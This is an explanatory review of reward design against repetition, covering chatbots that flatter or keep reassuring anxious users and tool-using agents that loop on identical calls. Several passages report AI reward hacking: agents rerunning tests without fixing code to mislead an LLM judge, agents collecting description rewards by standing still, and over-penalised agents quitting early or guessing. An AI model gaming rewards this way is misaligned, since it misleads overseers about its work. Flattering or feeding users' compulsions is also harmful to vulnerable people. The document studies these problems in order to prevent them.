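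This is somewhat reassuring, but each conversation had at most ten turns, so the test couldn't include someone who starts a new conversation about the same fear every evening for two months. The scores may also have risen partly because the simulated users, who were instructed to draw out unsafe answers, pushed harder as they went on.

### Ratings that cover more than one answer

If raters judged whole conversations, they would notice the fifth compliment or the eighth answer to the same worry. But one low score for the conversation doesn't show which answer lowered it. The reward for each answer could instead be the change it makes to the conversation's score, as in SubPO.

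Weilnhammer and colleagues scored conversations both turn by turn and as a whole. The average turn score correlated strongly with the overall score, at 0.87, so in short conversations, scoring every turn may work about as well as scoring the whole. They also report that intervening at early points of escalation reduced concerning behaviour. But they used the scores to audit finished chatbots, not to train them, and neither kind of score covers what happens across conversations.

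A developer could ask the same person for another rating after a week or a month and give the later rating more weight. This would change the reward, since the warm versions' advantage in Kirk and colleagues' trial shrank by 62% over 20 sessions. The effect would be limited, though, because the warm versions kept some of their lead. The later survey would have to ask not only whether people still like the chatbot, but also whether they sleep well, see their friends or feel able to decide things alone. The trial measured reactions to fixed versions, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on delayed ratings would behave.

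For verbal tics, a developer can penalise overuse across many outputs. Each answer that contains the feature would earn

reward = rating − c × (share of recent answers with the feature − target share)

whenever the share is above the target. In the goblin example, with a target of 20% and c = 40, the penalty cancels the 2 points from the rating once goblins appear in 25% of answers. Someone who reads 20 answers a week then meets about five goblins, which is as many as they can enjoy. Someone who reads 100 answers meets 25, for a total value of −100. A shared limit therefore suits the typical reader but not the heaviest users, who would need a count of their own.

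The developer also has to know what to count. OpenAI found the repeated mentions of goblins by comparing word frequencies after a launch, which is easy to do, but flattery and false intimacy have no single word to search for. If the penalty covers only goblins, the model may start mentioning raccoons instead. OpenAI's remedy was cruder than this formula because it removed the reward and the examples entirely. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained without them from the start.

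The most ambitious option is to reward long-term benefit directly. Denton and colleagues describe how recommender systems, which choose what people see online, moved from rewarding clicks to rewarding long-term use. But long-term use turned out to be a poor substitute for wellbeing, and rewarding it can mean rewarding addiction. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that chatbot designers could repeat this mistake. The warm versions made people want more AI companionship without any discernible benefit to their health, so a reward for return visits would probably have favoured those versions.

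When someone repeatedly asks for reassurance, the chatbot also needs a better option than giving the same answer again. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots not answer questions someone asks repeatedly, and that they pause conversations that have lasted for hours. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that patients instruct the chatbot to decline reassurance or send them back to their therapist. They warn that current models follow such instructions imperfectly, that a distressed patient can open a new session, and that checking whether the block works could become another compulsion. They add that nobody has evaluated their proposals yet.

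A chatbot would also have to tell compulsive questions from ordinary ones. A student who asks for the same explanation three times may not have understood it. Zaboski and colleagues propose looking at how the person knows when to stop. Someone using the chatbot for a task stops when the task is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. New information also matters, because asking about a mark on the skin again is a different question if the mark has changed since yesterday.

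### Cost, privacy and paternalism

Long-term effects are expensive to measure. Denton and colleagues say that diary studies and repeated surveys are hard to scale, and that changes in someone's life are hard to trace to a particular model behaviour. The effects may also be small. A simple comparison would need about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in wellbeing, though adjusting for starting scores would reduce that number. No developer could run a trial like that for every change in tone.

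A developer could collect later ratings from a few thousand people, estimate how quickly the appeal of each style fades, and use the results to correct the much larger number of immediate ratings. Kirk and colleagues' trial produced more than 37,000 sets of daily ratings, enough to estimate a trend for a handful of styles. The correction would need updating when the model or its users change. Counting words across outputs takes very little work by comparison.

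The privacy objection is strongest for reassurance, because the useful record is also the most sensitive one. A system can detect that someone has asked about cancer every night only if it stores a record of those questions. Several people in Barkhuff's sample worried about who could read their conversations, and for some this fear had itself become an obsession. Zaboski and colleagues add that general-purpose chatbots may lack the privacy protections of medical care and often don't state how long they keep data.

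Much of the problem can be handled without such a record. A limit on goblins needs only anonymous totals across all answers. Within a conversation, the chatbot can already see the earlier questions. For repetition across conversations, the person's device could store a fading count for each topic instead of the text, but only if the person has turned this on. Even a count labelled "cancer" reveals something, so the person should be able to see and delete it.

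The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. If an adult asks a question and likes the answer, it isn't obvious that a company should decide they have had enough. Some people in Barkhuff's sample said that reassurance from AI got them out of a spiral. Denton and colleagues accept that ideas of wellbeing differ between people and cultures, and don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with one idea of what is good for everyone.

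*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) replies that leaving everything to users is unrealistic. People with OCD often keep seeking reassurance even when they know it makes things worse, and many don't know that they have the disorder or that reassurance can worsen it. The paper therefore argues that developers have a duty not to build systems that reinforce the behaviour. This is partly convincing, because a chatbot trained to please people at each moment isn't neutral either. But it justifies changing the chatbot's default behaviour more than refusing to answer.

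A chatbot could answer the question properly the first time. If the person asks again with no new facts, it could point out that it has already answered, ask whether another answer would help, and offer to do something else. The person could turn this off, or ask for stricter limits as part of treatment. The chatbot would still make mistakes. An unnecessary remark about repetition is a minor annoyance, but refusing to look at a mark that has changed could delay a diagnosis.

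## How can tool-using agents be trained to stop useless repetition but keep useful retries?

Language-model agents that use software tools also repeat themselves, but their repetitions are easier to judge than repeated compliments or reassurance because a program can compare the results. In a tool call, the model writes a tool's name and arguments, such as a search for "parse_date" in a particular file. Other software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model sees before its next step.

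### Loops and retries

Suppose one agent runs a program's tests three times, editing the code before each rerun, while another searches the same unchanged file for the same phrase three times. A reward of 5 − 3n, where n is the number of earlier identical calls, would give both third calls −1. But the third test run shows whether the second edit worked, while the third search shows nothing new. The reward is the same for both because it depends only on the number of calls, not on what happened between them.

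*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates useless repetition from useful retries by whether the repeated call returns anything new. It counts a step as a loop if an earlier step in the same run used the same tool with the same arguments and got exactly the same result. Differences in spacing or in the order of the arguments don't matter.

This definition is simple to apply, but it misjudges some calls. An agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished gets "still running" each time, and each check after the first counts as a loop. A second attempt that ends in the same "connection timed out" message also counts as a loop, even if a third would have succeeded. But a useless call whose result includes the current time never counts as a loop, because the result changes each time.

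A changed request can also justify another call. *IACM-RL* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on conversations in which users change their minds, for instance by replacing a value they gave earlier. The agent should then call the same tool again with the new value, but a penalty based on the number of calls per tool would discourage this. Zhu and colleagues argue that outdated requirements left in the conversation can cause loops, so their agent keeps a record of the current goal and marks replaced values as stale.

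### Why do agents repeat calls?

One cause of useless repetition is the hidden history problem, in which an agent can no longer see all its earlier steps. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in, so many agents replace older steps with a summary. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tasks that agents solve through a series of tool calls. The agent looped in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history and in 57.3% when it summarised the history beyond 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words).

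They also had the model choose its next step at 300 points in these runs, with and without the record of its latest call. It repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

But an agent that can see from the record how often it has repeated an action still has to learn to use that count. Even with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word in 25.2% of runs. Adding a list of past actions to the summary didn't help either, and 62.7% of those runs had loops.

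### Learning from the agent's own loops

DeLoop trains the agent on pairs of actions from its own runs. In each pair, the rejected action is part of a loop, and the preferred action is the first later step that isn't a loop and isn't the same call. In one CodeGym task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same location each time, because it didn't mark that server as visited until later in the run. The repeated search becomes the rejected action, and marking the server becomes the preferred one.

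Both actions go with the history just before the loop, written x below. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the new policy with a frozen copy of the original model:

L(action) = log[probability under the new policy given x / probability under the original given x]

loss = −log σ(β × [L(preferred) − L(rejected)])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (0.05 here) controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one. No one has to label which runs succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed runs.

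Training on the preferred actions alone left loops in 37.7% of tasks, compared with 6.1% for training on full pairs of a preferred action and one to avoid. Replacing the preferred action in each pair with a random one left loops in 41.9%. The agent therefore needed both an example to avoid and a sensible alternative.

The clearest measure of what the agent learned is how often it tries to repeat a call, whether or not the software runs it.

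| Agent | Tasks in which it proposes an already executed call | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.8% | 15.0 | 25.1% |
| Untrained, with repeated calls refused | 71.3% | 14.7 | 25.3% |
| DeLoop | 13.6% | 4.7 | 25.9% |
| DeLoop, with repeated calls refused | 13.7% | 4.8 | 27.7% |

Refusing the calls left the agent's behaviour almost unchanged, while training removed most of the attempts.

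The training also reduced useful repeats, meaning repeated calls that returned something new. These fell from 10.6% to 5.8% of all steps, while loops fell from 24.9% to 2.5%. Runs also became much shorter, so the counts per task fell proportionally more, from about 1.6 to 0.3 for useful repeats and from about 3.7 to 0.1 for loops.

The agent could still partly distinguish useless repeats from useful retries. Chen and colleagues tested it at points where it had previously looped and at points where an earlier repeat had returned something new. DeLoop repeated the call 8.3% of the time where it had looped and 36.1% of the time where a repeat had returned something new, compared with 16.5% and 51.7% for the untrained model.

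### Did fewer loops mean more solved tasks?

Qwen3-8B hardly improved. Its rise from 25.1% to 25.9% is too small to mean much on 300 tasks, although the agent reached that result in a third of the steps. Two larger models gained more, with Qwen3-14B rising from 45.1% to 52.3% and Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%. These gains recovered most of what the two models had lost by summarising their history.

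Qwen3-8B failed more often in runs with loops (85%) than in runs without them (68%). But a hard task can cause both the loop and the failure, and other results suggest that the two are only weakly linked. Adding some randomness to the untrained model's choices raised its loop rate to 63.3%, yet it solved 29.3% of tasks in a single run. Training only on pairs from other kinds of task left the loop rate on CodeGym at 55.3% and raised success to 31.3%.

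Part of DeLoop's improvement comes from giving up sooner. At 250 points where the untrained model had looped, the trained one submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. It chose the recorded action that led out of the loop no more often than before. On the 164 tasks where it answered within four steps on average, 30.1% of its runs succeeded, the same rate as the untrained model achieved in 13 steps. Stopping early saved steps without a measurable loss. But most of those runs failed with either model, so this is weak evidence about tasks where persistence helps.

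Chen and colleagues also prove a limit that explains why an agent may stop early. Suppose that, whenever it makes a call, there is at least a probability δ that the call is a loop, given what the agent can see. If it may make only ε loops per task on average, then

average number of calls ≤ ε/δ

With δ = 0.2 and an allowance of half a loop per task, the agent can make at most 2.5 calls after the first summary, not counting calls that only observe or finish the task. An agent that can't recognise its repeats can avoid them only by doing less, so reward designers should track steps and success as well as loops.

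The results outside CodeGym were mixed. On a web research benchmark, a version trained on several kinds of task cut loops from 22.4% to 1.2% without changing accuracy. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, 83.5% of runs still had loops, and the success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

### Penalising the loop itself

The loop definition can also define a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues tried this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Penalising each looping step cut the loop rate to 15.0%, with 24.7% of tasks solved. A single reward for the whole run, based on whether it had loops, left the rate at 47.3%. As with the marginal rewards for reminders, the penalty works much better when it applies to the step that caused it.

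The size of the penalty determines which retries are worth making. Suppose a repeated call has a probability p of returning something worth 1 point, and otherwise earns a penalty of c. The agent should make the call if

p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of c = 0.1, the agent should retry whenever the chance of success is above 9%. With c = 1, the chance has to be above 50%, so the agent would abandon many sensible retries. Since a useless search usually wastes only a little time and computation, the penalty should usually be small.

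### A budget that grows with the task

Some rewards encourage extra calls by accident. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, reward agents for covering the calls in a reference solution. An agent can raise its coverage by trying more calls, so they added a penalty for going over budget:

penalty = 0.5 × (calls over budget) / budget

The budget is 1.5 times the number of calls in the reference solution, rounded up. A four-call task has a budget of six, so nine calls bring a penalty of 0.25. This part of the reward has a weight of 0.15, so each excess call lowers the reward by 0.0125. Covering one more of the four required calls adds 0.125. If nothing else in the reward changed, the agent could therefore make up to ten excess calls to find one required call without lowering its total reward. The penalty matters most when attempts are otherwise equally good.

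Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B without the penalty, and with a flat budget that allowed no extra calls.

| Version | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing budget | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On two of the three tool-use benchmarks, the flat budget did worse than no penalty, which fits the idea that agents need room to explore. But this result comes from one small model. The flat budget lowered its BFCL score by 6.6 points, barely more than the 6.4-point change from replacing the model that generated the training data. Abdelaziz and colleagues describe that 6.4-point change as noise.

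The budget also limits total calls rather than repeats, so an agent can run three identical searches within it without penalty but is penalized for a useful seventh call on a four-call task. Setting the budget requires a reference solution, which exists for prepared training tasks but not for most real work.

### Checks that can only take reward away

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) adds a repetition check to protect another part of the reward, the extra reward agents earn for completing each stage of a plan. The agents fix software and use a command line, and a language model judges whether they have completed some of the stages. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest something, an agent can mislead the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

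Their remedy is to check automatically for consecutive repetition, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. A step that fails a check gets a reward of −1 or lower, while passing adds no reward. In a successful run, a step in a completed stage normally gets 1.5, so a violation there lowers its reward by at least 2.5 points before GRPO rescales the rewards.

The checks don't apply to tasks where some attempts in a group succeed but fewer than 75% do. Each step's reward then depends only on the final outcome, so repetition brings no extra penalty.

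After a short training run, a model trained with the checks solved 56.0% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 49.4% for one trained without them. Training without the checks increased repeated commands by 66.8% over the untrained model, while training with them almost eliminated such repetition. This is good evidence that the judged reward was encouraging repetition, but the comparison removed all the checks at once, so it doesn't show how much the repetition check contributed.

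A rule against consecutive repetition should allow a test run, an edit and another test run, because the edit separates the two runs. It would miss an agent that alternates between two useless commands, and it could penalise an agent that is waiting for a job to finish.

Rewards for reasoning can have the same weakness. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that see images and rewards them at every turn for accurately describing the current scene and predicting the next one. An agent could in principle collect this reward by staying put and repeating the same description. Penalizing all repeated reasoning would be too broad, because the correct description of an unchanged scene stays the same. A small deduction, such as 0.1, only for reasoning that is both repetitive and wrong would discourage repeated mistakes without penalizing accurate descriptions, but the agent could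 still earn reward for standing still.

### When penalties teach agents to avoid tools

A strong penalty on tool calls can make guessing more rewarding than working. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each call subtracts 0.3, an agent that needs four calls to find the answer scores −0.2, while a wrong guess with no calls scores 0.

A modest penalty can have the same effect if it comes too early. Suppose a tool call at first raises the chance of a correct answer by only 5 percentage points, because the agent uses the tool badly, but would raise it by 50 points after practice. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, each call initially lowers the reward by 0.05 on average, so the agent learns to stop calling the tool before it learns to use it well.

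Chen, Singh and colleagues' experiments show that overdoing the training can reduce loops but leave the agent solving fewer tasks. With a learning rate almost four times as high, DeLoop's loop rate fell to 0.7%, one of the lowest of any version. But the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks, fewer than the untrained model.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, propose a method called EAPO that penalises tool calls mainly on easy questions. For each question the agent makes 16 attempts, at least two of them with the tools disabled. These two help to show whether it can answer without tools. The reward is then

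reward = [d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls)] × original reward

Here d is the share of the 16 attempts that failed, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. Attempts that use no tools are not penalized. β sets how fast the reward shrinks and is unrelated to the β in DPO.

Suppose each extra call halves the exponential term, and a correct attempt made two extra calls. If 14 of the 16 attempts were correct, d is 0.125 and the reward is about 0.34. If only 2 were correct, d is 0.875 and the reward is about 0.91. Because the formula multiplies the reward, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong answer that earns 0, however many calls the correct attempt made.

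Multiplying also has drawbacks. Useless calls in a wrong attempt go unpenalized, because the attempt's reward is 0 and multiplying leaves it at 0. An attempt with badly formatted tool calls gets −1, and extra calls shrink that penalty, just as a fading factor made the penalty for the fifth insult smaller than the penalty for the first.

Compared with GRPO, EAPO improved average scores on nine maths and knowledge benchmarks by 10.45% for Qwen2.5-3B, 7.27% for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.69% for Llama3.1-8B. Tool calls fell by 18.33%, 18.33% and 24.59%, respectively. All of these are relative changes. EAPO also changes how heavily training weights individual words, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

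The separate results give weaker support to the idea that the agent learned when not to use tools. For Qwen2.5-7B, calls per question fell from 2.87 to 2.08 on the knowledge benchmarks but rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99, on maths. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trained agent still made about one call per question, even though the original model solves 90.2% of those problems without tools.

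### Limits, blocking and outcome rewards

Penalties and preference pairs change which actions the agent tends to choose, so their effect remains after training. Limits and blockers that a developer adds to a finished agent only restrict what it can do.

| Method | Effect on the learned policy | When repetition is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | Reinforces useless calls along with useful ones in successful runs | Allows any retry |
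| Limit on total calls | None if added after training | Can end the run just before a retry succeeds |
| Refusing repeated calls | None if added after training | Can hide a new result |
| Charge beyond a growing budget | Favours shorter runs, with or without loops | Allows some retries, then charges for all further calls |
| Penalty for the same call and result | Discourages loops and sometimes encourages giving up | Allows retries that return something new, but penalises waiting |
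| DeLoop's pairs | Discourages loops more strongly, with the same risk | Same, and the agent also makes fewer useful repeats |

Rewarding only the outcome is the safest choice for retries, and it reduces loops somewhat. In Chen, Singh and colleagues' comparison, DPO on pairs ranked by task success lowered the loop rate to 34.7%. But a run that succeeds after ten useless searches gets the same reward as one that succeeds without them, and if every attempt fails, the reward doesn't distinguish better steps from worse ones. Wang, Friedland and colleagues found that their agent, trained on outcomes alone, improved for 15 training steps and then lost nearly all of the gain by step 20.

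Hard limits help control costs, since even a well-trained agent can get stuck, but they are a poor way to improve its work. Ending a run as soon as a detector found the CodeGym agent stuck lowered its success rate from 25.1% to 21.7%. Reminding the agent that it was stuck didn't reduce loops.

A blocker has to act before the call runs, so it can't check whether the result would be new. The one in the CodeGym tests returned the earlier result with a warning. After a successful edit, a blocker like that could show the agent the old test failures and lead it to undo a working fix. It would be safer to block only calls that read information, and to clear the list of past calls whenever the agent or anyone else changes something those calls might read. Even then, the model uses compute to write each blocked call. The agent with the blocker used 24,900 tokens per task, slightly more than without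 it, while DeLoop used 12,700.

All of these methods need to handle timeouts and waiting separately from other repetition. If a connection times out twice and works on the third try, DeLoop's rule marks the second try as a loop. The rule also can't use the successful third try as the preferred action, because it is the same call. A developer could leave temporary errors out of the training pairs and penalties, and allow a few retries with increasingly long pauses. For slow jobs, a tool that returns only when the job has finished would remove the need to keep checking.
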